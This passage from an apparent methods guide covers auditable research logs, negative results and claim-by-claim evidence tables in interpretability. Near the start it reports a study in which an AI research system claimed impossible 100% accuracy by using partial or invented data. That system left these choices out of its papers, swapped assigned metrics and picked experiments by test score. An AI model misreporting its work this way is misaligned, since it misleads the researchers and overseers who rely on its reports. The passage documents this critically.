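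Crashed and abandoned runs are easy to leave out of a log. If the launch script writes each log entry when the run starts and adds the outcome later, an unfinished run leaves a line with no result. *Auditable AI-Assisted Research Writing* (2026) sensibly lists the number of failed and aborted AI model calls as not obtainable instead of zero, because its ledger covers only sessions that ran.

### What papers leave out

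AI systems that carry out whole research projects log their work automatically, so researchers can study what their papers omit. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) gave two such systems an invented classification task. They had deliberately mislabelled 20% or 30% of the test data, so accuracy should not have been much above 80% or 70%, respectively. One system, The AI Scientist v2, reported 100% in three of its 20 runs. It had used only part of the data or made up its own, and its papers sometimes didn't mention this. It also replaced some of the metrics it had been told to use.

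The same system had to choose which of five experiments to take forward. It chose the experiment with the worst training and validation results 49% of the time when that experiment had the best test score, and never when its test score was also the worst. Readers of the finished paper would see one good test score but not the four experiments the system rejected.

Luo and colleagues then had an AI model look for four kinds of flaw in these projects, some of which they had inserted by hand. The model was right 51% of the time from the paper alone, which is about chance. With the logs and code it was right 74% of the time, but it still flagged 30% of the sound projects as flawed. Because it received the logs and code together, we can't tell how much the logs alone contributed.

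Some researchers publish their records as an open notebook. In *Functioning coactivation, not Fisher, recovers published residual-MLP mechanisms*, Mayner compared ways of grouping small pieces of a network's weights into mechanisms. Mayner registered the prediction that a measure called Fisher cosine would recover the known groups best. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, it scored −0.01 and its main rival scored 0.99, so Mayner recorded the claim as refuted. The plan for a larger language model required splitting the data so that no document appeared in two parts, but the dataset didn't identify its documents. Mayner recorded "no verdict" for the original question and answered an amended one separately, whereas an ordinary paper could easily have reported only the amended question.

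### A ledger with a withdrawn headline

Lam-Muir (2026) kept a ledger of predictions and their outcomes in *The Ignition Is Real, and It Lives at the Readout*. The paper studies a small model that repeatedly passes its internal state through the same layers before answering. On questions that chain together up to ten facts, the right answer jumps to first place in a single pass, which is called ignition.

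The paper was going to present, as one of its main claims, that the internal state almost stops moving at that moment. Before submission, Lam-Muir ran controls with criteria fixed in advance. In raw units, the state moved twice as much after ignition as before. Relative to the state's own size, it moved 0.40 times as much, and its direction changed 0.06 times as much. The apparent lull had come from changes in the state's size, so Lam-Muir withdrew the claim and recorded the withdrawal in the ledger. A different planned test had demoted another main claim after two days.

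The replacement claim is that the state's direction changes sharply at ignition. In raw coordinates, the change was 1.62 times the earlier average, above the required 1.5. In the coordinates the output layer uses, it was 1.46, so Lam-Muir reports that version as unconfirmed.

The ledger is in Lam-Muir's own repository, so readers have the usual reason to doubt its dates. Lam-Muir describes it as "provenance of pre-commitment, not evidence for the claims". This is right, because the claims that survived still depend on their own tests.

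### From a published number back to the model

For the invented test of the attention head, the regeneration chain would have four links:

1. The exact weights file, the software versions and the prompts.
2. The raw outputs, which here are the logits for "is" and "are" on every prompt.
3. The script that counts the correct answers and calculates the interval.
4. The number or figure in the paper.

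A manifest lists a content hash for each link. If someone reruns the chain and gets a different accuracy, the hashes help locate the cause. If the raw outputs still match, the analysis has changed. Otherwise, the cause is in the model, the prompts or the computing environment.

The hash has to come from the contents of the file. *Evaluating Governed LLM-Driven ML Experimentation* (2026) gives each trial identifiers for its code change, run, metrics and decision, but these are hashes of the trial's name, so they would stay the same if someone altered the files. The released ledgers do have content hashes. But the release leaves out the raw run logs, so readers can recompute the paper's totals from the ledgers but can't check the ledgers against the runs.

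Readers also need to know which file each number comes from. *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (2026), an interpretability paper about fine-tuning, has an appendix listing the stored results and scripts used for its figures and tables.

### A full set of records

The most complete example in interpretability is *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts*, which covers a research programme on what makes four open models refuse requests. In it, Reblitz-Richardson reports the failed moral controls and the steering result described earlier.

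| Record | What it contains or does |
|---|---|
| Claim ledger | Has a row for every number, and a draft that states a number without a row counts as wrong |
| Register of superseded claims | Lists voided results together with their replacements |
| Manifest | Gives each number's content hash, its origin, and the figure or table it supports |
| Figure scripts | Redraw each figure from a small stored data file |
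| Verification script | Checks that the paper's copies of shared numbers match the master copies |

The calibration found six ways a measurement could produce a plausible number without working properly, each in one or two of the models. In one case, Reblitz-Richardson added up what every component of OLMo-3-7B-Instruct contributes to the refusal direction. The sum should equal the amount the model actually writes, giving a ratio of 1, but the ratio was 3.05. The calculation had skipped a normalization step that this model applies to each block's output. The original check required only a ratio of at least 0.90, so 3.05 passed. The new check also sets an upper limit of 1.10, and the corrected ratio is 0.9999.

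In another case, the sign of the score depended on the layer where it was measured. At layer 16 the score was +0.82, which made Llama seem much easier to push towards refusing than towards complying, but its answer was already determined by that layer. At layer 12 the score was −0.28.

The register lists 3.05 and +0.82 with their replacements, so that nobody copies them from an old draft into a new one. It also lists a claim based on 11 pairs of prompts and the weaker claim, based on 23 pairs, that replaced it. According to the programme's list of amendments, a later experiment replaced the weaker claim too, but the paper's description of the register stops at the second version. If nobody keeps a register up to date, readers who rely on it can end up replacing one voided result with another.

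A figure script that starts from a small data file tests the plotting, not the calculations that produced the file. To check those calculations, a reader needs the underlying arrays, which Reblitz-Richardson deposited in a public archive with a hash for each file. The verification script compares copies against a master copy, so it would miss an error in the master copy. The argument that several other results avoid one of the six failures depends on an unreleased audit. Reblitz-Richardson acknowledges this, and also acknowledges being unable to estimate how many failures went unnoticed.

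### How much raw data to keep

Activations take up a lot of space. Storing the residual stream after each of the 80 layers of Llama 3.3 70B requires about 1.3 megabytes per token at 16-bit precision, or roughly 650 gigabytes for 500,000 tokens. Mayner stored activations for 500,000 tokens from each of four runs, but the model had only 67 million parameters.

With an open-weight model, anyone can recompute the activations from the prompts, so the researcher doesn't have to save every activation. A reasonable minimum is to save the result for each prompt and the activations at the places the claim is about. With only averages, a reader can't try another metric or see the effect of dropping some prompts.

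Keeping detailed results can also save computing time. When one of Reblitz-Richardson's tests on Llama was inconclusive, a calculation from the saved results took an afternoon and no GPU time. It showed that the key ratio had an interval from −2.3 to 4.9 and that even the largest feasible run would not settle it, because Llama was already refusing nearly everything in that test.

### Exact and approximate matches

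A rerun on a different GPU may not give exactly the same numbers, because computers round after each addition and the order of additions can vary. In BF16, a common 16-bit format, the representable numbers between 256 and 512 are two apart. Adding 1 to 256 twice gives 256, because each result is rounded back to 256, but adding the two 1s together first gives 258. GPUs split long sums into parts, and the split can depend on the type of GPU and on how many prompts it processes at once.

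*Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) describes earlier tests with 12 combinations of GPU type, GPU count and batch size. Accuracy on a mathematics exam varied by up to 9%, even though decoding always selected the most probable next token. Rounding differences build up to this size over long answers, where one changed token affects everything after it. Most circuit tests measure a single prediction, so rounding is less likely to change their results.

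Exact matching is possible, but it requires more memory or slower computation. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that 32-bit precision largely removes the nondeterminism but doubles the memory needed for the weights. Software that gives the same result at any batch size slows matrix multiplication by about 20%. The 2026 paper's version of this software also gives identical results on different types of GPU.

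Most studies need to require an exact match only for numbers computed from the stored outputs, where the script does ordinary arithmetic, and can allow a tolerance when somebody reruns the model. The researcher can set the tolerance beforehand by running the same prompts at several batch sizes. The tolerance matters most near a threshold. Under the kill condition described earlier, 335 correct answers out of 400 refute the claim and 334 are inconclusive, so a single answer that flips because of rounding would change the verdict.

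### Closed and retired models

If a company keeps a model closed or withdraws it, outsiders can't rerun the model. The researcher can still store every request and response, with the date and exact model version, so that others can rerun the rest of the analysis. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (Fujimura, 2026), AI agents carried out five studies and had to supply one command that regenerates every reported number, table and figure without calling an AI model. For a claim about internals, the company would also have to release the activations at the tested locations in the model.

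Readers can use stored outputs to check the arithmetic, but not to confirm that the model produced them. In *Let's Strengthen Verifiability If We Can't Enforce Reproducibility*, Hicsonmez, Samet and Marlet (2026) found that the share of papers with public code fell in 2025 at all five leading conferences they examined. They therefore propose that reviewers at least compare experiment logs with the paper and rerun the script that calculates the scores. In a trial with five reviewers, a short script took about 5 minutes and a longer one 45 minutes to an hour. They acknowledge that someone could still forge the result files. Running the researcher's code on a secure third-party server would make forgery harder, but they think it would be too expensive to expect soon.

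The best protection for a claim about the internals of a closed model may be a second test on an open-weight model. The second test can't confirm the original result, but other people can repeat it.

### Wrong results that regenerate perfectly

The ratio of 3.05 would have come out the same on every rerun. In the abstract of an earlier paper, Reblitz-Richardson had also reported that late layers of a model were 7 to 15 times as fragile as early ones. Activations are larger in late layers, and correcting for this reduced the ratio to about 2. Reblitz-Richardson had read the result many times without questioning it, and noticed the error only when rereading the ledger after publication.

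In one of Fujimura's studies, an AI agent tested whether summaries of satellite images help match wetlands with similar water patterns. A reviewing agent regenerated the paper and got a byte-identical file. It also found that shuffled summaries had changed the results about as much as the real ones. The first agent had written a rule for this case before seeing the results, but didn't follow it in the abstract. The final version states that the improvement "was not established". Rerunning the code could not have revealed this error, because the fault was in what the abstract said about the numbers.

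A log can also be incomplete or false. *Auditable AI-Assisted Research Writing* points out that an idea rejected aloud leaves no trace in the record unless someone writes it down. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) observes that an automatic tracker records only what somebody set it up to record, and that nothing forces anyone to compare the report with the tracker's records. A dishonest researcher could also write the whole log after finishing the work. Regular outside timestamps make that harder, but they can't reveal runs that the researcher kept on another computer.

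### Logs that nobody can read

AI research agents can record every command and message, so their logs are more complete than a person's notebook but may be too long to read. *Formally Verified Autoresearch for Analyzing the Expressivity of Multi-Head Attention* (2026) reports that it took substantial review to find out which approaches had succeeded, failed or been abandoned. Its AI agent's log included long stretches of monitoring stalled searches, as well as a supposed new result that was weaker than a known one.

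The usual answer is to have another AI system read the log. In *DiscoveryAgent*, Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026) inserted errors into a paper describing an AI agent's research and gave eight people an hour to find them. The four who had the paper and code found an average of 0.25 inserted errors each. The four who also had the research records and an AI auditor to question found an average of 3.50. The groups were very small, and nobody received the records without the auditor, so the study can't separate the benefit of the records from that of the auditor. Queen and colleagues also chose errors that contradicted the code or the logs, and this kind of search is suited to finding such errors.

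The way records are organized affects how easily auditors can find false claims. In a second test, AI auditors checked reports from three research systems. The strongest auditor did almost perfectly on DiscoveryAgent's records, which store each query with its report and the code at that point, but less well on the other two systems' records. One altered report left out a warning that the same data was used both to choose a model and to evaluate it. All three auditors that checked this report missed the change because the evidence, though in the log, was scattered across separate experiments. *Artifact-centered Claim-aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents* (2026) therefore argues that records should link each claim directly to the files that support it.

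AI auditors make mistakes too. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) uses an AI auditor to work out from transcripts who proposed, decided and corrected what. The auditor reads each message in two separate passes, and two of three further checkers have to confirm any contribution found in only one pass.

People also decide which logs to publish. Lam-Muir, who delegated much of the coding to an AI agent, released a curated selection of transcripts. And an agent's notes can be wrong. In three of Fujimura's five studies, after the software automatically shortened the agent's conversation history, the agent mistook an old message for a new one and extended its own deadline by up to 260 seconds. Fujimura took the times from a second agent's records instead.

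## Publishing negative results that others can use

Other researchers can use a logged failure only if they know what kind of failure it was. "It didn't work" might mean that the idea was wrong, the test was too small, or the script had a bug.

### Five kinds of negative result

| Kind | Example | What the report needs |
|---|---|---|
| Refuted prediction | Accuracy should have fallen below 80%, but the whole interval lies above it | The prediction, its threshold and date, and whatever part of the claim survives |
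| Effect too small to matter | Removing a head costs about 1 point of accuracy | The smallest effect that would matter, the reason for choosing it, and an interval that excludes it |
| Test too weak to tell | The interval runs from a 3-point gain to a 5-point loss | The interval, and the sample size that would settle the question |
| Broken measurement | The script cut off the model's answers | The fault, how the researcher found it, and which earlier numbers it invalidates |
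| Method that loses to a simpler one | A probe on SAE features works, but an ordinary probe works better | Both scores, the tuning effort behind each, and any job the simpler method can't do |

A result from a weak test is inconclusive, and a result from a broken measurement is void, so neither refutes the claim. If a simpler method outperforms an interpretability tool on a task, that is a reason not to use the tool for that task, but the structure the tool found in the model may still be real.

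### Showing that an effect is too small to matter

A result that isn't statistically significant doesn't show that an effect is absent, because a large effect can go undetected in a small sample. In equivalence testing, the researcher chooses the smallest effect that would matter and must then show that the true effect is smaller.

Suppose a researcher wants to leave an attention head out of a proposed circuit, and the circuit must match the model's accuracy to within 3 points. They run two one-sided tests at the 5% level, one against a loss of 3 points or more and one against a gain of 3 points or more. The head passes both if the 90% confidence interval for the change in accuracy lies entirely between −3 and 3.

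If ablation changes *b* of *n* answers from right to wrong and *c* from wrong to right, accuracy drops by (*b* − *c*)/*n*, with a standard error of about √(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*n*)/*n*. The drop is 1 point in each of these invented cases:

| Prompts | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | 90% interval for the drop, in points | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 | 2 | −2.7 to 4.7 | Inconclusive |
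| 400 | 10 | 6 | −0.6 to 2.6 | Too small to matter |
| 4,000 | 100 | 60 | 0.5 to 1.5 | Too small to matter, but not zero |

An ordinary significance test would return "no effect" for the first two cases, although only the second is informative. The researcher has to set the margin beforehand, since widening it to 5 points would make the first case pass as well. Passing also doesn't show what happens when several heads are removed at once. If removing any one of ten heads lowers performance by 1 point, removing all ten might lower it by 10.

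### Sparse autoencoders against ordinary probes

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported that sparse autoencoders (SAEs) had performed worse than a simpler method. Nobody has a list of a model's true features to check SAEs against, so the team tested them on the practical task of detecting harmful requests from the activations of Gemma 2 9B. The training set had 4,046 prompts, some disguised with jailbreaks. A further 3,850 prompts came from other datasets and used jailbreaks absent from the training set.

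The team predicted that a probe limited to a few SAE features would not pick up accidental patterns in the training data and would perform better on the unfamiliar prompts. It measured success by AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one (0.5 is chance). A linear probe on the full activations scored 1.0 on familiar prompts and about 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. No single SAE feature could fit even the training set. Probes with about 20 features did well on familiar prompts but distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones, the opposite of the prediction.

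The SAEs had been trained on ordinary text rather than conversations, which might have put them at a disadvantage, but further training on chat data closed only about half the gap. The team also trained linear probes on the SAEs' reconstructions of the activations. On unfamiliar prompts, these probes scored 0.048 lower than probes trained on the original activations, or 0.039 lower after the chat training, so the reconstructions had lost some of the relevant information.

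The cause is still unclear. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, or the SAEs may have failed to learn those concepts. Smith and colleagues came to doubt whether even a perfect SAE should have outperformed a linear probe. Their result is good evidence for using a linear probe to detect harmful requests in this model, but it doesn't show which part of their reasoning was wrong.

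SAEs did help clean the data. One feature responded to question marks, so the team noticed that only the harmless prompts included questions. Fixing this also helped the linear probe, so the comparison somewhat understates the value of SAEs. However, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found such data flaws with simpler methods. They tested many datasets, and SAE probes rarely performed best. In *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, they recall being "initially tricked by promising results" that disappeared once they found a strong baseline.

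DeepMind's team lowered the priority of basic SAE research. It said that its probing results alone would not have justified this, but that other groups had also found SAEs disappointing for probing, steering and making models forget information. The team expected SAEs to remain useful in some situations, but speculated that the field had over-invested in them.

One commenter considered the test unfair because a linear probe learns the human definition of harmful intent from labels, whereas an SAE is supposed to find the model's own concept, which may be slightly different. The commenter suggested predicting the model's behaviour instead, such as whether it will refuse. The objection is reasonable against using the result to judge what SAEs find, but not against the conclusion about which detector to use.

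Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, replied that SAEs are more promising where labelled data are missing. For example, a researcher who knows that a classifier relies on gender could remove its gender features without collecting examples labelled by gender. Marks acknowledged that deleting gendered words had also worked well on the task used to demonstrate the method.

SAEs are still in use. In December 2025, Google DeepMind released SAEs for all ten Gemma 3 models, though *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* confirmed that work on SAEs was a lower priority. The technical paper, *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), attributes the release to "a surge of recent work using SAEs". The team trained the new SAEs with a penalty on features that are active too often, an idea it had tried in its post on negative results. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) still calls SAEs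 "a valuable tool".

The case for SAEs as the main route to understanding models has weakened. Korznikov and colleagues built partly random SAEs that nearly matched fully trained ones at probing (0.69 compared with 0.72). Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that a model's own MLP neurons describe its activity as sparsely as SAE features do. Newer tools also compete with SAEs. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained models to describe activations in ordinary language and used them to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release.

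The interpretability teams at DeepMind and Anthropic have since shifted from trying to decompose models completely towards more immediate safety problems. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* explains DeepMind's change, and Lindsey (2026) explains Anthropic's in *Interpretability team priorities update*.

### A gain that came from cut-off answers

Sadasivan (2026), in *Disposition Distillation at Small Scale*, tried to train small language models in habits such as checking their work. An unreleased draft reported a gain of 15.3 points on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. The evaluation had limited every answer to 512 tokens, and doubling the limit reversed the result.

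| Token limit | Original model | Trained model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 14.6% | 29.9% | +15.3 points |
| 1,024 | 36.0% | 28.0% | −8.0 points |

The higher limit raised the original model's score by 21.4 points and hardly changed the trained model's, so the cut-off had mostly hurt the original model. Sadasivan says that the cut-off hurt the trained model's answers more, but the figures contradict this.

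The draft's other main result, a 33.9-point gain in acknowledging uncertainty, came from a judging procedure that favoured the trained model. When an AI judge scored both models under identical instructions, the trained model scored 12.07 out of 25 and the original 12.39.

The corrected HumanEval result is a loss of 8.0 points, or 13 problems. If the two scores were independent, the 95% interval would run from an 18-point loss to a 2-point gain. That rules out the reported improvement but doesn't firmly establish a loss. Comparing the models problem by problem might give a more precise answer.

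Sadasivan later trained a probe to predict from a model's final activations whether its answer to a cooking question was correct. For Gemma 4 E2B, the probe's AUROC was 0.683 in cross-validation on 100 answers, but only 0.516 on 193 new prompts. The probe failed because this was below the required 0.63, as was the whole of a rough 95% interval (0.43 to 0.61). The new prompts were evidently harder, since the model got 28% of them right compared with 58% before, and this may explain part of the drop.

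Sadasivan counts a repeat on SmolLM2-1.7B as a second failure. But that model answered only nine of the new prompts correctly, so the interval is about 0.3 to 0.7, and the test was too weak to show whether this was a failure. Readers can examine such problems because Sadasivan released the prompts, activations and labels, and rerunning the probe analysis doesn't require a GPU.

### An acceptance test that rejected the right answer

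Uyar, in *What Survives Control Calibration?*, tested a strict rule for accepting an explanation of a network. Each candidate explanation combined a simple algorithm with a mapping from its variables to places in the network. Its score, in bits, was the length of the explanation plus the length of the corrections needed where its predictions were wrong, so lower scores were better. Uyar fixed three conditions in advance:

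1. The candidate scores within 0.01 bits per example of the best candidate.
2. It predicts new data better than null explanations of similar complexity, such as ones that use random places in the network.
3. It still beats the nulls on a different kind of data, without refitting.

Uyar planned to test 120 candidates in each of three settings, but none qualified. The settings were an artificial system with a planted algorithm, a small transformer trained on the indirect object identification task, and GPT-2 small on the same task.

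Uyar then tested the planted algorithm with the correct mapping, and it didn't qualify either. Its advantage over the nulls, measured from a score that only the best 5% of them reached, was exactly zero on both kinds of data. This was a failed positive control, so the rejections in the other two settings aren't evidence against the candidates. Perhaps the best nulls already predicted the artificial system as well as possible, so the true explanation couldn't beat them.

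The rule also had a fault that made every rejection inevitable. It could assess a candidate only if there were enough nulls of similar length, and in all three settings the best-scoring candidate had too few of these. No other candidate came within 0.01 bits of the best, so the first condition excluded every candidate that the rule could assess, whatever the nulls scored.

In the two language-model settings, the closest candidates that could be assessed under the rule also predicted worse than the nulls, by 0.155 and 2.34 bits. Uyar considers this stronger evidence of failure, but it comes from the same comparison that could not detect the planted algorithm. In GPT-2 small, 28 of the 120 candidates could not be evaluated.

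Uyar limits the conclusion to this family of acceptance rules and recommends checking that planted explanations can pass. Anyone designing such a rule should run this check first in an artificial system, and should also confirm that at least one possible set of results would lead to acceptance.

### Why negative results go missing

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* notes "surprisingly few negative results" on practical uses of SAEs. One reason is that careers depend on publishing new findings. Lan and colleagues point out that checking part of someone else's paper takes time and brings little prestige.

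Researchers also may not want to announce that an idea is wrong when the real problem could be a bug or poor tuning. Ruling out those problems can take longer than the original experiment. Many researchers would have moved on instead of retraining their SAEs in several ways to make the comparison fair, as DeepMind's team did.

A researcher who can't finish this work can still publish the code and outputs with an honest label, such as "failed, cause unknown, no positive control". This can save the next person from repeating the same setup.

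### Where to publish them

| Outlet | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Workshop | Reviewers see the work, and a short paper is enough | Deadlines are fixed, and discussion usually ends with the event |
| Journal of negative results or replications | The record is permanent and reviewed | It usually requires a complete paper |
| Forum post | It is quick, suits partial results and invites objections | Checking is uneven, and posts can be hard to find later |
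| Appendix of retired hypotheses | Readers see the failures beside the claims that survived | People who don't open the paper won't find them |
| Continuous-review platform | Anyone can add a correction or a rerun at any time | The proposed platform has no community of users yet |

DeepMind published its SAE results as a forum post because it didn't consider them a good fit for a paper. The format worked well here, since the forum's editors promoted the post and readers raised objections in the comments. A less famous team might have received no replies. Anthropic publishes minor results in its regular updates and asks readers to treat them like preliminary findings a colleague mentions at a lab meeting.

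Lan and colleagues propose a platform that would host replications, failed experiments and partial results, together with their code. Researchers could continue one another's unfinished work and receive credit for small contributions. Their public profiles would show the reviews they had written, although they could also review anonymously. Unlike a journal or an archive, the platform would encourage people to keep checking a result after publication.

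For negative results, the most useful feature of the platform Lan and colleagues propose may be a record of which claims depend on which others. If someone refuted an assumption, the platform would mark the claims that rely on it as doubtful and alert the people following them. Lan and colleagues leave trials to future work. The main risk is that researchers who have little reason to check papers now will have little reason to do so on a new website, unless employers start to value its profiles.

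### When the negative result is wrong

A false negative can do lasting damage if it persuades people to abandon a good idea. Suppose researchers test 200 ideas, of which 60 are right, and each test has a 50% chance of detecting a right idea and a 5% chance of passing a wrong one. They will get about 37 positive results, 7 of them wrong, and 163 negative results, 30 of them wrong. About 19% of the positive results and 18% of the negative ones are wrong.

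The study of single neurons may be a real example. Interpretability researchers largely turned to other units, including SAE features, after finding that one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked instead at what each neuron adds to the model's output. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B responds to seemingly unrelated prompts about a password-cracking tool and the fourth Gospel, but it promotes the word "John" in both cases. Neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of sampled cases.

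Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field misread its early evidence. Almost none of the neurons in the last layer of an influential image model were easy to interpret. After ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same model size and training data, at least 99% were. Cammarata presents the broader argument as a working hypothesis.

Neurons do respond to unrelated inputs, as originally observed, but if these newer studies are right, it was a mistake to conclude from this that neurons are a poor unit to study. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* found that neurons were about as effective as trained methods for steering models, but usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

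A negative result needs the same scrutiny as a positive one, including a positive control and a serious attempt to make the method work. Researchers should also claim only what they tested. DeepMind's result, for example, is about detecting harmful requests in Gemma 2 9B, not about SAEs in general. Researchers should also state what would justify trying again. DeepMind's team said it might return to SAE research if someone made significant progress on the core problems of SAEs.

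## Setting out each claim with its evidence in a table

The same paper can contain a well-tested claim and a weak one. A claim-level evidence table has one row per claim, giving its test, result, scope and verdict, so readers can judge each claim separately instead of trusting or rejecting the whole paper.

A grade for a whole paper can reveal little about whether a particular claim in it is right, as *Claim Graphs for eLife Neuroscience Papers* (Mainen, 2026) shows. Mainen split ten papers from the journal eLife into 173 claims and verified about 28 of them. Six of the papers also have a badge, and the only gold one belongs to a brain-imaging study of guilt, although Mainen had verified none of its 18 claims. The paper with the most verified claims, 13 out of 20, has silver. The badges probably reflect how well the researchers documented their data and code.

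In medicine, reviewers using the GRADE system rate their certainty about each outcome separately, as high, moderate, low or very low. They might have high certainty that a drug lowers blood pressure but low certainty that it prevents deaths, even if the same trials measured both. They lower a rating if studies disagree, the estimate is imprecise, the evidence is only indirectly relevant, or unfavourable studies seem to be missing. GRADE ratings usually draw on many studies, whereas a claim about a model's internals often depends on one.

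### What goes in each row

The example below again uses the invented claim that a model relies on one attention head to choose between "is" and "are". Earlier runs suggested the head mattered in prompt template A but not in template B. Suppose the researcher registers a separate claim for each template and tests each claim on 400 new prompts.

| Column | What it records | Entry for template A |
|---|---|---|
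| Claim | One sentence, worded no more strongly than the test allows | The model relies on this head to choose the verb |
| Scope | The model, the prompts, and how far beyond them the claim extends | This model, on template A only |
| Test | The intervention and the measurement | Replace the head's output with its average, and count correct verbs |
| Kill condition | The result that would end the claim, and when the researcher registered it | The whole 95% interval lies above 80% (12 May) |
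| Result | The number and its uncertainty | 75% correct (70.8% to 79.2%) |
| Baseline | What happens without the claimed effect | 95% with nothing removed, and at least 83% after removing any of 20 other heads |
| Artifact | The script and stored data that rebuild the result | The script's name and content hash |
| Deviations | Each departure from the plan, with its date, its reason, and whether the researcher had seen the result | None |
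| Verdict | The outcome under the registered rule | Supported |

On template B, the model gets 91% right (88.2% to 93.8%). This whole interval lies above 80%, so the verdict in that row is "refuted". A single grade for the paper could not convey both results.

The verdict column also needs entries for unsettled claims. Mainen began with the label "unverified" but found it too broad, because a claim might lack data, lack code, or need more computing power than the checker has, and each problem has a different remedy. In the paper with 13 verified claims, a change in plotting software blocked verification of three others. The simulations behind the figures worked, and each script needed a one-line fix.

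Mainen also recorded which claims depend on which others. One study of fear learning searched the brain for regions that showed an effect, then tested for the effect in those regions using the same participants. Every result from those regions depends on this choice, and correcting for the number of regions searched doesn't remove the bias. A table can show this dependence with a "depends on" entry that points to another row.

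### Proposals for grading claims

Mechanistic Validity's *Verdicts* sets out the most detailed scheme for interpretability. The scheme draws on GRADE and has five tiers, each of which adds requirements to the one before.

| Tier | What the evidence must show | Example from the site |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed | The claim is precise and refutable, and someone has measured something relevant | An SAE feature that responds mainly to nouns |
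| Causally suggestive | Removing the component changes the behaviour more than removing a random one of the same size | The IOI circuit |
| Mechanistically supported | The component is also sufficient for the behaviour, affects it more than other behaviours, and does so consistently | The year-completion circuit |
| Triangulated | Methods with different assumptions agree, and the mechanism appears in new kinds of prompts or another size of model | Induction heads |
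| Validated | Researchers know what every component does, have confirmed a new numerical prediction, and have tested where the mechanism stops working | A one-layer model that does modular addition |

Two further verdicts sit outside the tiers. "Underdetermined" means that the evidence fits several explanations. For example, a circuit for completing code documentation might track variable names or copy from a fixed position, and the patching results fit both accounts. To decide between them, someone would have to test prompts on which the two accounts predict different outputs.

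"Disconfirmed" means that the evidence contradicts the claim. Mechanistic Validity's *Verdict* page on this category distinguishes three cases: a prediction fails, the finding is an artifact of the measurement, or the thing the claim names is not separate from something else, as when a "bias circuit" is indistinguishable from the circuit for knowledge about gender. The person giving the verdict must also state which parts of the original work remain valid.

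A claim's weakest kind of evidence limits its tier. A claim with excellent causal experiments but an unreliable measurement stays at "proposed". This is better than averaging across the kinds of evidence, because good experiments can't compensate for a meaningless measurement. Mechanistic Validity's *Verdict Anatomy* also requires a partial verdict to list what nobody has addressed, so that people can't cite only the favourable part.

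A more basic problem is that the tiers combine how well researchers have tested a claim with how much the claim explains. Suppose 20 teams confirm that removing a certain attention head lowers a model's accuracy. The claim would remain "causally suggestive", because the next tier requires the head to be sufficient for the behaviour, which nobody had claimed. GRADE avoids this problem by rating only certainty. A table can avoid it by showing the strength of the claim in the claim column and using the verdict column only to record whether the claim survived its test.

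The same problem affects the site's rating of induction heads as "Triangulated". Several methods agree that these heads exist and help models continue repeated sequences. But when Redwood Research tested a simple account of how the heads work, the account recovered only 35% of a small model's performance. The rating therefore suits the claim that the heads exist and have this effect better than it suits the account of how they work.

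Lan and colleagues propose software that traces a claim back through the assumptions and plots it depends on. It would give each statement a degree of truth between 0 and 1, and recalculate when someone refutes an assumption. They sketch letter grades from A to E for one property, whether a circuit is as small as it can be, with cut-offs from 0.95 to 0.60. They don't justify the cut-offs, and intend the grades as suggestions that people can accept or reject.

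*The Free-Recipe Limit* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) has a public scorecard for the predictions the researchers had registered. Of the 26 claims listed, 18 were supported, 5 failed, 2 remain untested and 1 was mixed. The study concerns the order in which models learn skills during fine-tuning, not model internals, but the same kind of scorecard would work for claims about internals.

Höfler, Kräplin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluate What Is Claimed to Be Confirmed*, designed the Falsification Assessment Form for the behavioural and health sciences. A reader, reviewer or author completes its 11 items once for each claim that a paper presents as confirmed. The items cover, for example, what results would have led to the opposite conclusion and which other explanations remain. The completed form gives a list of concerns but no score, because Höfler and colleagues think the importance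 of each concern depends too much on context.

One item covers how the researchers combined several tests. With three independent tests at the 5% level, a false hypothesis passes about 14% of the time if one success is enough, but about 0.01% if all three must succeed. Höfler and colleagues correctly describe requiring every test to succeed as more severe, but their formula gives that rule a lower severity than a single test.

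| Proposal | What gets a grade | Who grades | What lowers the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRADE | Certainty about one medical outcome | Reviewers of the evidence | Inconsistent, indirect or imprecise results, or signs of missing studies |
| Mechanistic Validity | A claim about a mechanism | Anyone who applies the criteria | New evidence that the claim fails a requirement of its tier |
| Lan and colleagues | A claim and whatever it depends on | Software suggests a grade, and people decide | The failure of an assumption |
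| Chen and colleagues | Each registered prediction | The authors | A failed prediction, or a control that removes the effect |
| Mainen | The result of one analysis, usually in one panel of a figure | One outside analyst | A failed check of data, code or dates |
| Höfler and colleagues | A claim presented as confirmed | A reader, reviewer or author | Nothing, because the form lists concerns and gives no verdict |

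Lee and colleagues grade whole methods instead. They rate sparse autoencoders, probing, attention maps and concept bottleneck models (which make predictions from concepts that experts have labelled) on whether their claims are falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. No method meets all three standards, which is a reasonable warning about the field. But a method's grade is a poor guide to any one claim. Probing gets the top grade for reproducibility, which Lee and colleagues define as holding on inputs unlike the original ones. Yet when von Klinski and colleagues tested eight published lie-detection probes, each failed at least one test, while their own new probe passed them all.

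### Grading the IOI circuit

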